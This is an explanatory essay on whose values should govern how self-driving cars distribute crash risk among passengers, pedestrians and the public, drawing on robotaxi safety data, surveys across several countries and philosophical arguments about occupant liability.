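# Whose preferences should govern self-driving cars: passengers, the public and different cultures

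## What a self-driving car decides about other people's safety

A self-driving car, usually called an "autonomous vehicle" (AV) in research papers, drives without a human controlling it. Engineers grade automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. The driverless cars now on public roads are at Level 4, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions, with no human supervision. Most of the automation that private buyers can get is Level 2, which helps with the driving but requires a human to stay alert and ready to take over.

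Every driver distributes risk among people on the road. A driver who pulls wide to pass a cyclist lowers the cyclist's risk but raises her own and that of anyone coming the other way. People do this by habit, and nobody asks them to state a rule. In a self-driving car, software does it by following instructions that engineers wrote or patterns it learned from data before the car encountered the cyclist. How the car distributes risk therefore depends on somebody's values. These could be the values of the passengers, the public, or the particular society in which the car drives, and they can conflict.

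### Driverless services in late 2026

Most driverless cars that carry the public today are robotaxis, which a company owns and passengers hail with an app. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the fullest public record of any operator. In September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its service at 14 cities, and in October the company opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a footprint of 30 cities and had completed 390 million kilometres of automated driving by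 October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). The 30 cities seem to include places such as London, where Baidu is still testing.

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. (Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).) Over the distance covered by June, average human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian, and Waymo's cars had 7. For cyclists the figures were 65 and 9. Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% below the human rate, and its rate of crashes with any injury was 82% below.

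These are Waymo's own figures, and they cover only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. They include no separate figure for deaths, which are so rare per mile that even this distance is too short to show a reliable difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, published its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers reviewed crash reports from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The gap was smaller in San Francisco (35%), and Waymo did very slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample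 was small. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

An outside count agrees with Waymo's own, which is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets. This evidence covers only Waymo. IIHS points out that other American operators do not publish their mileage, and without it nobody can work out a rate. Crash counts alone are misleading. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November that the safety record of driverless taxis is about ten times as good as that of human drivers, but 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026) reports his claim without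 any crash counts to support it.

A good crash record also doesn't show how the cars divide the remaining danger among people. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside its car or outside. This is a sensible way to measure safety, but it doesn't show whom the software favours. A fleet could halve everyone's risk and still leave pedestrians with most of the risk that remains. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now carry no passenger on nearly half the miles they drive in California, so any conflict over safety on those miles is between people outside the car.

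### How the software weighs one person against another

*Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) divides a self-driving car's software into perception, decision-making and control. Perception collects information about the surroundings from the car's sensors. Decision-making selects a route, then a manoeuvre such as overtaking, then the exact path. Control converts the path into a steering angle and a speed.

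The weighing happens in the decision-making stage. The software predicts where everyone nearby may go over the next few seconds, generates a number of paths that the car could follow, scores each one and picks the best. In a much simplified form, the score is a cost:

cost of a path = the sum, over everyone nearby, of (chance of harm × severity × weight), plus penalties for delay, discomfort and breaking traffic rules

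A path's risk distribution is how it divides the chance and severity of harm among the people on the road. Weights set how much each person's safety counts relative to other people's. If every weight is one, an injury counts the same whoever suffers it. If the weight on occupants (anyone riding in the car, owner or not) is raised to two, an injury to one occupant counts as much as the same injury to two people outside.

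Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. The cyclist is a vulnerable road user, the usual term for a person on the road without a protective shell. In this invented example, squeezing past within the lane carries a 4-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist and a 1-in-a-million chance of injuring the car's one occupant. Swinging over the centre line lowers the cyclist's risk to 1 in a million but raises the occupant's to 3 in a million, because the car is closer to oncoming traffic. If the car weights both people equally and ignores the risk to oncoming drivers, the close pass has a total risk of 5 in a million and the wide pass 4, so the car swings wide. If it counts the occupant's risk double, the totals become 6 and 7, and it squeezes past. The car could also wait behind the cyclist, and whether it does depends largely on how heavily it penalises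 delay.

A self-driving car can weigh one person's safety against another's even if no engineer sets the weights explicitly. For example, the penalties for passing close to a bicycle and for crossing the centre line together determine how the car balances the cyclist's safety against the safety of people who could be hurt in a head-on collision. If the software learns from recordings of human driving, the balance depends on how those drivers behaved. Lim and Taeihagh warn that the software can also learn correlations with a pedestrian's age, gender or physical health, and so put more risk on some groups than on others.

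Much of the public argument has been about crash dilemmas, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the car's choice determines who is harmed. For example, a car with one occupant is doing 50 kilometres an hour when its brakes fail, and five pedestrians are on the crossing ahead. If it goes straight on, it kills them. If it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the occupant. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) describes three versions: several pedestrians against one passer-by, one pedestrian against the car's own passenger, and several pedestrians against the passenger. The paper answers the objection that such cases are too rare to matter by arguing that with millions of cars on the road even unlikely events will happen, and that the programming has to include a rule for them even if they never do. That seems right as far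 as it goes, since a program with no line about brake failure will still either swerve or go straight on.

If the car gives everyone equal weight, it swerves when the brakes fail, sacrificing its one occupant to save five people in the crossing. It carries on into the crossing only if its occupant's weight exceeds five. In the cyclist case, any weight above one and a half changed the outcome. A car that counted its occupants double would therefore sacrifice its occupant in the brake failure but still crowd cyclists every day.

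Both cases need a rule set in advance, because there is no time to consult anybody. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a mild example of this problem, from a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes to request confirmation from remote staff before going on. The requests came in faster than the staff could clear them, and cars stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Nobody was hurt, but a car one second from a collision would not have time to stop and ask.

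### Who has a stake, and who gets to settle it

Occupants have a stake because the car can kill them. The owner of a private car is often an occupant, whereas a robotaxi belongs to a company, which risks money and reputation in a crash but not injury. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles bear some of the risk without getting a journey from it. Manufacturers write or buy the software, may have to defend it in court, and need customers. Lim and Taeihagh worry that such incentives could lead companies to favour some road users over others. The wider public lives with the resulting traffic, and the state makes the rules of the road. Bonnefon and colleagues list consumers, manufacturers and government as the groups that may be able to decide. That list includes pedestrians only as voters and leaves out children and foreign visitors.

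Arguments on this subject often confuse the question of what the car should do with the question of who has the authority to decide. A person can be sure that the car should swerve into the barrier and still think that the law shouldn't force this on an owner. Another can have no opinion about the barrier and insist that parliament decide. "It's my car" is a claim about authority, whereas "Five deaths are worse than one" is a claim about conduct and, even if true, doesn't establish who has the right to write the software.

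The simplest position is casualty minimisation, under which the car should take whichever path harms the fewest people, including its occupants. Many papers call a car that follows this rule "utilitarian", after the theory that judges acts by the total good they produce, although a utilitarian would also care about things a head count ignores, such as how many years of life each person has left. Under this rule, the car in the brake failure should hit the barrier. When outcomes are uncertain, the natural extension is to minimise expected harm. Bonnefon and colleagues leave open whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall when its passenger is likelier to survive than the rider. Under the extended rule, it should swerve if hitting the wall has the lower expected harm. I think the best argument for casualty minimisation, and one its critics have to answer, is that it gives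 a better chance of survival to someone who does not know whether she will be in the car or on the crossing. The opposite design is the self-protective car, which guards its occupants whatever the harm to others.

The main philosophical rival to casualty minimisation holds that some ways of harming people are wrong even when they save more lives. In a stock example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do it, although the numbers are the same as at the crossing. In the version with several pedestrians ahead and one passer-by off to the side, the passer-by is in no danger until the car turns towards her. On this view, steering into her wrongs her in a way that failing to spare the others does not wrong them. Self-driving cars pose a problem for the view because it often relies on a distinction between doing harm and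 letting it happen. A human driver who freezes and goes straight on can seem to be letting harm happen, but a programmer who wrote "go straight on" two years earlier did something too. Defenders can answer that the passer-by's complaint is about being made a target, and that it doesn't matter when the instruction was written. It is less clear what the view implies about steering into a barrier and harming the occupant, since the occupant chose to ride in the car that creates the danger.

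Many answers to the question of who should set the rules for self-driving cars appeal to people's preferences, a word that covers four different things. A woman who owns a car and walks to work may have a buyer's wish for a car that puts her and her children first. As a citizen, she may think all cars should follow the rule that kills the fewest people. This is a moral judgement, which means she can give reasons for it and could be mistaken. As a pedestrian, she has an interest in staying alive, and so does the baby in her pram, who has never formed an opinion about cars. She may also have a right that nobody steer a car into her to spare others, and if she does, that right holds whatever anyone prefers.

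Surveys can record wishes and judgements, but they measure interests poorly, as the baby shows, and no majority in a survey can create or cancel a right. Wishes, judgements, interests and rights also enter the software differently. A formula that scores possible paths can add up interests and trade them against each other, whereas a right would rule out certain paths before the scoring starts. Engineers would call the first a penalty and the second a hard constraint. One person's wishes and judgements can also conflict. The Americans surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues approved of cars that minimise casualties and wanted other people to buy them, but would rather have ridden in cars that protect their own passengers.

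## What people want from their own car and from everyone else's

The evidence that people approve of one kind of car and want another for themselves comes mainly from six online surveys. Bonnefon and colleagues ran them between June and November 2015 and published the results in the journal *Science* in 2016. The 1,928 respondents lived in the United States and earned 25 cents each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

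### Six surveys from 2015

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that had to kill either its one occupant or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the occupant. They then placed the ideal car on a scale from 0 (protect the occupant at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. Their median prediction for real cars was 70, so they expected cars to favour occupants somewhat more than they thought ideal.

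The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the occupant for a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives saved, was already strong at five, and reached about the level of the first survey. The low figure for one pedestrian is consistent with wanting to minimise casualties, because one person dies either way. But it suggests that respondents favoured the occupant when the numbers were equal, while later studies mostly found the reverse.

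In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding alone or with someone else. Even with a relative aboard, they rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not, with an average between 54 and 66 out of 100, allowing for sampling error. They then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. With a relative aboard, the median was 50 for the self-protective car, which would kill ten or 20 pedestrians to save its passengers, and 19 for the casualty-minimising car, so typical respondents were undecided about the first and fairly sure they didn't want the second.

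In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, first by how moral each program was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and then by how likely they were to buy a car with it. A car that killed its own occupant to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's use, but 33 for purchase. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. Respondents therefore had no general objection to killing one person to save ten, and gave fewer points only when that person was the buyer. This is the clearest evidence of the gap in any of the surveys, because respondents had a fixed number of points to divide, so a general dislike of self-driving cars can't explain the drop.

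The last two surveys dealt with the law. In the fifth, 376 people read about a human driver or a computer that could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as equally moral whether the driver or the computer made it, with a median of 70. They were more willing to have the law require it of software than of human drivers, but average support stayed below the midpoint even when software would save ten people (between 33 and 46 out of 100). In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car with and without a regulation requiring it to minimise casualties. The median was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it.

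The survey responses were milder than Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, suggested when he told MIT News' *Driverless cars* that "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs." A median of 50 for the self-protective car indicates indifference, and 33 out of 100 is fairly high for a car that would kill its buyer. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) also points out that the third survey's respondents slightly preferred to buy the casualty-minimising car when they imagined riding alone, which is how people make most car journeys. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who wrote a commentary on the surveys, told MIT News that they showed "a deep ambivalence", which seems more accurate than Rahwan's description.

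All these answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say in a survey they would choose, not what they do. In 2015 nobody could buy a self-driving car, and hardly anyone had ridden in one. The scenarios also made the occupant's death certain if the car swerved. A real buyer would face a very small chance of such a crash and would weigh it against the price and boot space. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios left out uncertainty, and they warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion at the very start of a new public issue and might not last.

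### Imagining the crash from inside or outside

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested how much people's perspective affects whom they think a self-driving car should sacrifice in a crash. In six online studies and a laboratory experiment in Denmark, respondents made this choice while imagining themselves as the occupant, the pedestrian or an observer. In most of the studies, some respondents had five seconds to answer and others had at least 30.

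The simplest study set one occupant against one pedestrian. Of those who imagined being the occupant, 32% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 23% of those who imagined being the pedestrian. People leaned towards saving themselves, but about two in three of the imaginary occupants still chose to sacrifice themselves. Time made a bigger difference than viewpoint. Of the hurried respondents, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with time to think. The researchers excluded about a quarter of their sample for answering too slowly in the hurried group or too fast in the other, which makes this comparison slightly less reliable.

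When the car held two occupants instead of one, time pressure had a much larger effect on people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. Only 4% of those who had to answer quickly chose to sacrifice themselves to save the two occupants, compared with 60% of those who were not rushed. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Frank and colleagues think that people who answer quickly follow a simple rule against running over someone in the street, and that counting lives takes longer.

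Another of their results is a reason to be wary of programming cars from survey answers. Moving the occupant from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that respondents would sacrifice the pedestrian. The car drove itself in both pictures, and neither showed a steering wheel, but respondents apparently still held the person in the "driver's" seat partly responsible for the crash.

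In the Danish experiment, 128 people each judged 28 crashes from all three viewpoints. With time to think, they sacrificed the pedestrians in 58% of cases as occupants, 50% as observers and 43% as pedestrians. The number of lives at risk mattered more than the viewpoint. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were about four fifths lower when there were four of them instead of one.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found much the same in Germany. They ran four experiments, with between 312 and 388 people each, that weighed one person's life against the lives of one, two, five or ten others. Participants who imagined being the car's occupant were less willing to sacrifice the occupant than those who imagined being the pedestrian, however many lives were at stake. Yet most participants in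 the occupant's role would sacrifice themselves to save a group of pedestrians, and most in the pedestrian's role would do the same to save several occupants.

It is easy to choose self-sacrifice when looking at a diagram, so virtual reality is a useful check. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, had people experience the danger from inside the car or from the road. According to Mayer and colleagues, those inside were less willing to have the car go off a cliff, but both groups agreed on saving the larger number of people. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car and included cases where the driver could sacrifice himself. People became more willing to do so as the number of lives saved rose from one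 to five, after which their willingness levelled off.

The results of these experiments match those of the 2015 surveys for large groups but not for a single pedestrian. Only 23% of the American respondents in 2015 would have sacrificed an occupant for one pedestrian, but most participants in the studies by Frank and colleagues did so, as did most of the Germans. The Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of respondents, also found a weak preference for pedestrians. Perhaps people feel more sympathy for the pedestrian when they have to choose between two pictures than when they are asked what they approve of. The 23% figure is poor evidence that the public would favour occupants over an equal number of pedestrians.

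### Choosing which car to buy

Most of the perspective experiments asked what a car should do, but not who would pay for it. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, combined the two questions. They argued that the 2015 surveys had produced the gap by showing respondents only the occupant's perspective, although everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. In each of two experiments, 300 people had to divide £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its occupant and one that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians.

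People who read that they were the occupant put about £10,000 less into the swerving car than into the other car. Those who read that the occupant was a stranger called Sam put £10,600 more into the swerving car, and those who read that they could be either the occupant or one of the ten pedestrians put £30,000 more into it. The second experiment, which left the stranger unnamed, gave similar results (£6,000 less for people who were the occupant, £28,400 more for those who could be either). In a third experiment, also with 300 people, willingness to buy the car and to ride in it shifted in the same way, even when the story included a relative.

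These effects are very large, but the new wording changes the question as well as the viewpoint. Martin and colleagues describe the odds of being an occupant or a pedestrian as even. A respondent could just as reasonably count 11 people, ten of them on the road, and conclude that the swerving car gave her ten chances in 11 of living, in which case even a perfectly selfish person would choose it. A real buyer, unlike this respondent, knows that she will be sitting in the car she buys, and that the car that might hit her when she is on foot will usually be someone else's. Asking people to choose a car without knowing whether they will be inside it or on the road comes close to asking which rule all cars should follow, and most respondents in 2015 already favoured minimising casualties as a general rule.

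Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) challenge the 2015 result more directly in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. They surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan, offering cars that always saved the most people, always saved the occupants, always saved pedestrians, or chose at random. As a rule for all cars, 55% of the British respondents chose saving the most people, and 46% wanted the same for their own car. In Japan, 55% chose saving pedestrians as the general rule, and 57% wanted it for their own car. Only 23% of the British and 16% of the Japanese respondents wanted to buy the car that always saved its occupants.

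The researchers then asked respondents to imagine a young relative, and many chose the car that would protect the child. When the child would often ride in the car, the share who wanted a car that protected its passengers rose to 57% in Britain and 40% in Japan. When the child would often be out on foot, 50% of British respondents and 74% of Japanese respondents wanted a car that saved pedestrians.

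Takaguchi and colleagues also had respondents choose between pairs of cars with different programs and prices, to work out what each program was worth to them. On average, the self-protective car would need to cost about £3,200 less than the casualty-minimising one for British respondents to find the two equally attractive, and about £6,500 less for Japanese respondents. This is the opposite of what the 2015 surveys would predict, at least for buyers who aren't thinking about their families.

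The finding about regulation held up better. At the outset, 74% of the British respondents said they were likely to buy a self-driving car, but only 47% did if every car had to protect its occupants. Average willingness to buy, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.1 to 4.1 both under that rule and under a rule to save the most people. People can hardly have rejected the self-protective rule because they feared their car would sacrifice them. Some may have disliked having no choice. Others may have become less interested in the cars after picturing a fatal crash, since the first question came before the survey described what the cars would do. If so, part of the fall from 59 to 21 in the American survey may also be a reaction to the crash scenario rather than to the law.

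In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) surveyed 460 people in China about a car whose brakes fail with five pedestrians ahead. Respondents said whether they would design a car in each of four ways and whether they would buy it.

| How the car behaves | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises casualties | 55.7% | 44.1% |
| Minimises the highest risk of death that anyone faces | 58.3% | 55.7% |
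| Protects its owner | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Protects its owner against pedestrians, but saves the larger group when only pedestrians are at risk | 83.9% | 77.4% |

As in America, more people would design the casualty-minimising car than would buy it. But on this comparison, the American preference for self-protective cars did not replicate. The self-protective car was no more popular with buyers than the casualty-minimising one, and the small difference between 44.1% and 41.5% could easily be chance.

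The "hybrid" car in the last row complicates these results. In a conflict between its owner and five pedestrians, it kills the pedestrians, just as the self-protective car does, yet almost twice as many people would buy it. It may have seemed less ruthless because it also saves pedestrians in other crashes, or respondents may have liked a description that mentions saving the many. The order may also have mattered, since respondents always saw this car last. Whatever the reason, most of them said they would buy a car that put its owner first if the description also mentioned something else. Among those who rejected all four cars, 11 wanted engineers to avoid such crashes altogether by making the cars slower or more reliable, a sensible answer that the survey did not offer as an option.

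Other studies found roughly the same pattern as in the United States. Takaguchi and colleagues cite Liu and Liu's survey of 580 people in China, which found no clear moral preference between saving the most people and saving the occupants. Respondents would still pay more for a car that protects its occupants. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, warned of the same conflict in Japan between what people think is moral and what they would buy. Takaguchi and colleagues later found little sign of it there unless a relative was involved.

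All of these surveys focus on crash programming. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treated it as one feature among several. The 1,032 Korean respondents compared cars that differed in five ways: whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian, who was liable for an accident, the yearly chance of an accident, whether the algorithm could be personalised, and the price. From many such choices, a statistical model can estimate how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a car's appeal.

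On average, whom a car protected had no significant effect on how attractive Koreans found it. A lower chance of an accident made cars considerably more attractive, as did making the manufacturer or software developer liable instead of the driver. These results are a useful corrective to surveys that describe cars only by whom they would kill. Koreans may still care whom a car protects, though. Men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protected the driver, so the lack of an average effect may partly reflect opposite preferences cancelling out. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (2021) takes the view stated in its title, which suggests that the question is still open.

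### People who have met a self-driving car

If stated preferences are weak evidence, researchers can instead study people who have seen the cars make decisions. In the laboratory study *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) showed 34 people pictures of unavoidable crashes, recorded whom each person would save, and then revealed what a supposed artificial intelligence had decided. They measured the brain's response with electrodes on the scalp.

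Participants generally saved pedestrians over occupants and larger groups over smaller ones. They found the car's decision much less acceptable when it differed from their own. A mismatch also produced a stronger electrical response, beginning about a third of a second after the decision appeared. The researchers suggest that a car might one day use such signals to detect when a person finds its behaviour unacceptable. But surprising events in general are known to produce this kind of response, so it can't show whether a person objected morally or had only expected a different decision. The participants were also looking at drawings of other people's crashes, and in a real crash a rider's objection would come too late to change the outcome.

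Participants in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) had more experience with self-driving vehicles. In the first experiment, 141 of the 254 Chinese participants said they had used fully self-driving vehicles, though many of them may have been describing driver assistance. Participants judged decisions made by a human driver or by software, both before and after learning the outcome. They generally preferred decisions that saved more people, and they preferred to leave the decision to a human. The experiments did not compare the views of experienced riders with those of other participants.

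In the Danish experiment, participants who had experience of self-driving cars had 45% lower odds of sacrificing the pedestrian than those without it. Experience might make people trust the car to protect its occupants, or people who already cared about pedestrians might have been keener to try one. The experiment had 128 participants, mostly young, in 2019, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

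None of this research covers robotaxi passengers, who now take more than a million rides a month in California alone. Those rides show that many people will get into a car without knowing how it weighs their safety against a pedestrian's, but not which weighting they would choose, because robotaxi apps don't offer a choice of crash rule. Passengers also aren't buying the car, so the purchase question that produced the 2015 gap hardly arises for them.

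### Is the gap hypocrisy?

One explanation for the gap is that people make themselves sound more selfless than they are when asked about morality, but answer honestly about what they would buy. Mayer and colleagues tested part of this in a fifth experiment, in which 1,380 people imagined being a pedestrian in the path of a car with five occupants. In one group, people said directly whether the car should save them by killing the five occupants, and 41.0% said yes.

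The others saw that statement alongside a harmless one about the month of their birth. They reported only whether exactly one statement was true, or whether both were true or both false. Because the researchers knew how common each birth month is, they could estimate how many people wanted the car to save them without learning any individual's view. The estimate was 40.1%, practically the same. The method can reveal when people exaggerate to look good. In a study during the Covid pandemic, it lowered the estimated share who washed their hands properly from 94.5% to 78.1%. So the people who said they would die for five others do not seem to have said it to look good.

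That test covered pedestrians but not buying, so it can't rule out that the car buyers of 2015 were trying to look good. But they made little effort to do so. In the same survey, they called the casualty-minimising car moral and said they probably wouldn't buy it, which someone trying to impress a researcher would have kept quiet about. They wanted other people to have such cars, which is less than admirable, and Bonnefon and colleagues see this as a social dilemma that may call for regulation.

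A second explanation is that people answer one question as citizens and another as buyers. A father can believe that the fairest rule is to save the most people, and also that he owes his daughter more than he owes ten strangers, so he can refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice her without contradicting himself. This explanation fits the swings that Takaguchi and colleagues found when they put a child in the car or on the pavement. It fits the American results less well. Buyers in the points exercise marked the car down for killing its own occupant though no child was mentioned, so self-interest must account for some of the gap.

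The wording of the questions also explains some, and possibly much, of the gap between what people want from their own car and from everyone else's. Changing the respondent's seat, involving a relative or describing the same behaviour more kindly changed the answers substantially. But wording can't explain everything, because when researchers in the United States, Denmark and Germany showed people the same crashes from the occupant's position and from the pedestrian's, respondents leaned towards saving whichever person they imagined being. This conflict of interest is well established but moderate, and most people in either position will put the others first when enough lives are at stake.

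The gap between what people approve of and what they would buy is much less certain. It is clearest when respondents imagine their family in the car, and it shrinks or disappears when they think only of themselves or have a safety record and a price to consider. People answer one question as citizens and the other as buyers, which explains this pattern better than hypocrisy does. Manufacturers and ministers still should not treat the figures of 59 and 21 as a sales forecast.

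## Whether the people in the car should come first

Most people lean towards saving themselves when they imagine riding in a self-driving car. This preference explains why a company might build a car that protects its occupants first, but wanting to be safe doesn't give anyone the right to endanger a stranger. Defenders of occupant priority make four main arguments: people are morally allowed to put their own lives first, a manufacturer owes more to its customer than to a passer-by, the choice belongs to the person whose life is at stake, and self-protective cars will save more lives because they will sell faster.

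These arguments don't all support the same degree of occupant priority. A mild form only breaks ties, saving the occupant when she and a pedestrian face equal risks. A stronger form gives her safety twice the weight of a pedestrian's. The self-protective car goes furthest, and an argument that justifies the tie-break may be far too weak to justify such a car.

### Saving yourself, and having a car do it for you

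Ordinary morality lets people favour themselves to some degree. Hardly anyone would condemn a driver for not steering off a cliff to spare a stranger. If she may save herself when she is driving, it seems she may also ride in a car that does it for her.

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) put a case of this kind to 46 experts, most of whom had worked on developing self-driving cars. A boulder falls into the road, and the car must either hit it, killing the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Three experts insisted on saving the occupant however the interviewers changed the details. One of them pointed out that nobody would accuse a human driver who saved himself, and thought software should be treated the same way.

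According to *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017), a driver who stays on course and kills pedestrians to save his own life may escape punishment by pleading a "state of necessity". The details vary by country, but he generally has to show that he faced a serious danger that he had not voluntarily caused and could not otherwise avoid, and that his response was proportionate. A programmer faces no danger, and lawyers disagree about whether the defence covers someone who kills one stranger to save another. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would accept a program that killed several pedestrians to save one passenger.

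The moral permission may be just as hard to transfer. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines Sherry, a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of hers and heads toward Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can save him only by steering into a ravine. Kauppinen leaves open whether Sherry may save herself, since requiring her to drive to her death might be too demanding. But he thinks a neutral person steering her car by remote control would have to choose the ravine, and an engineer who programs a car in advance is in much the same position. He also points out that the moral demand on a user is much smaller than the demand on Sherry, because the user accepts a minute chance of death, while she would have to accept almost certain death.

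This reply seems strong. The permission to save oneself applies to people in danger, and it is plausible largely because their death is imminent. Nobody buying a car or writing its software is in that situation.

### What a manufacturer owes its customers

An engineer might answer that she isn't neutral, because the occupant paid her company. Similarly, a bodyguard puts his client ahead of everyone else in the crowd, and nobody thinks worse of him for it. One of the three experts who insisted on saving the occupant had heard from different companies that the occupants' survival comes first.

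A bodyguard may not pull a bystander into the line of fire to protect his client. His contract entitles the client to his own efforts, but it can't give away the safety of someone who never signed it. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) accepts that companies often do nothing wrong by satisfying their customers' preferences as far as they can, but treats self-driving cars as a different case. An airbag protects the occupant without putting anyone else in more danger, so a manufacturer can fit as many as customers will pay for. But when counting the occupant's safety double changes what the car does, it protects her by moving risk onto someone else.

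Carmakers already sell something like occupant priority. A heavy car protects the people in it partly by putting the people it hits in greater danger, and anyone can legally buy one. This precedent is awkward for critics of occupant priority, though it may only show that regulators have been lax about heavy cars.

*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* also doubts that companies would respect an ethical limit that reduced their profits. If they would not, the law has to set the limit.

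### Who creates the danger

Kauppinen's main argument is that occupants should bear more of the risk than people outside the car, because the occupants chose to create it.

The argument draws on the ethics of self-defence, where philosophers call a person "liable" to a harm if she has lost her right against it through something she did. Being liable is different from being to blame or deserving to suffer. In one of Kauppinen's examples, three students running home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop, and she can avoid them only by swerving onto the footpath, where a man is walking. Kauppinen thinks she must not swerve, although that puts three lives at risk instead of one, because the students' recklessness forced the choice on her. In a second version, the three are marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent off the closed course. They could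 not have known they were in traffic, so Kauppinen thinks they keep their rights and the driver should swerve.

Kauppinen concludes from cases like these that people are liable if they could have known that their action might create such a danger, acted voluntarily, and could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice. He applies this to Jerry, the user of a well-maintained self-driving car that suddenly veers towards a sunbather. The software can let the car hit her or send it into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but he knew or should have known that using a car might endanger somebody's life, and he could have stayed at home. The sunbather did nothing comparable. The programmer, who has no special duty to either of them, must therefore by default direct all or most of the risk towards Jerry.

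Since Jerry was careful, Kauppinen considers him only slightly liable, and ideally he and the sunbather would share the harm. Because they can't share a fatal crash, Kauppinen suggests that the car might divide the risk between them, endangering Jerry's life with a probability of 4/5 and the sunbather's with a probability of 1/5. A computer could easily draw lots in the middle of a crash, which a human driver couldn't do.

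Eight of the experts whom Milford and colleagues interviewed took a similar view of the boulder case, reasoning that the occupant had chosen to take the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Adding more people to the car didn't change their minds. One expert applied the same reasoning even to children, because their parents had put them in the car.

Kauppinen's own conditions for liability don't cover every passenger. A four-year-old in the back seat did not choose the trip. Kauppinen also excuses a driver who is a heart attack patient's only way of getting to hospital in time, and the same reasoning might excuse a disabled man who can't leave home without a robotaxi. Because the car can't reliably identify which occupants are liable, a rule that treated them all as liable would be unfair to some.

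Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, two philosophers whom Kauppinen quotes, argue that ordinary users are not responsible for crashes, because someone whose car crashes did the same thing as every other user and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that an unlucky user may be blameless, but that this doesn't settle who should bear the cost.

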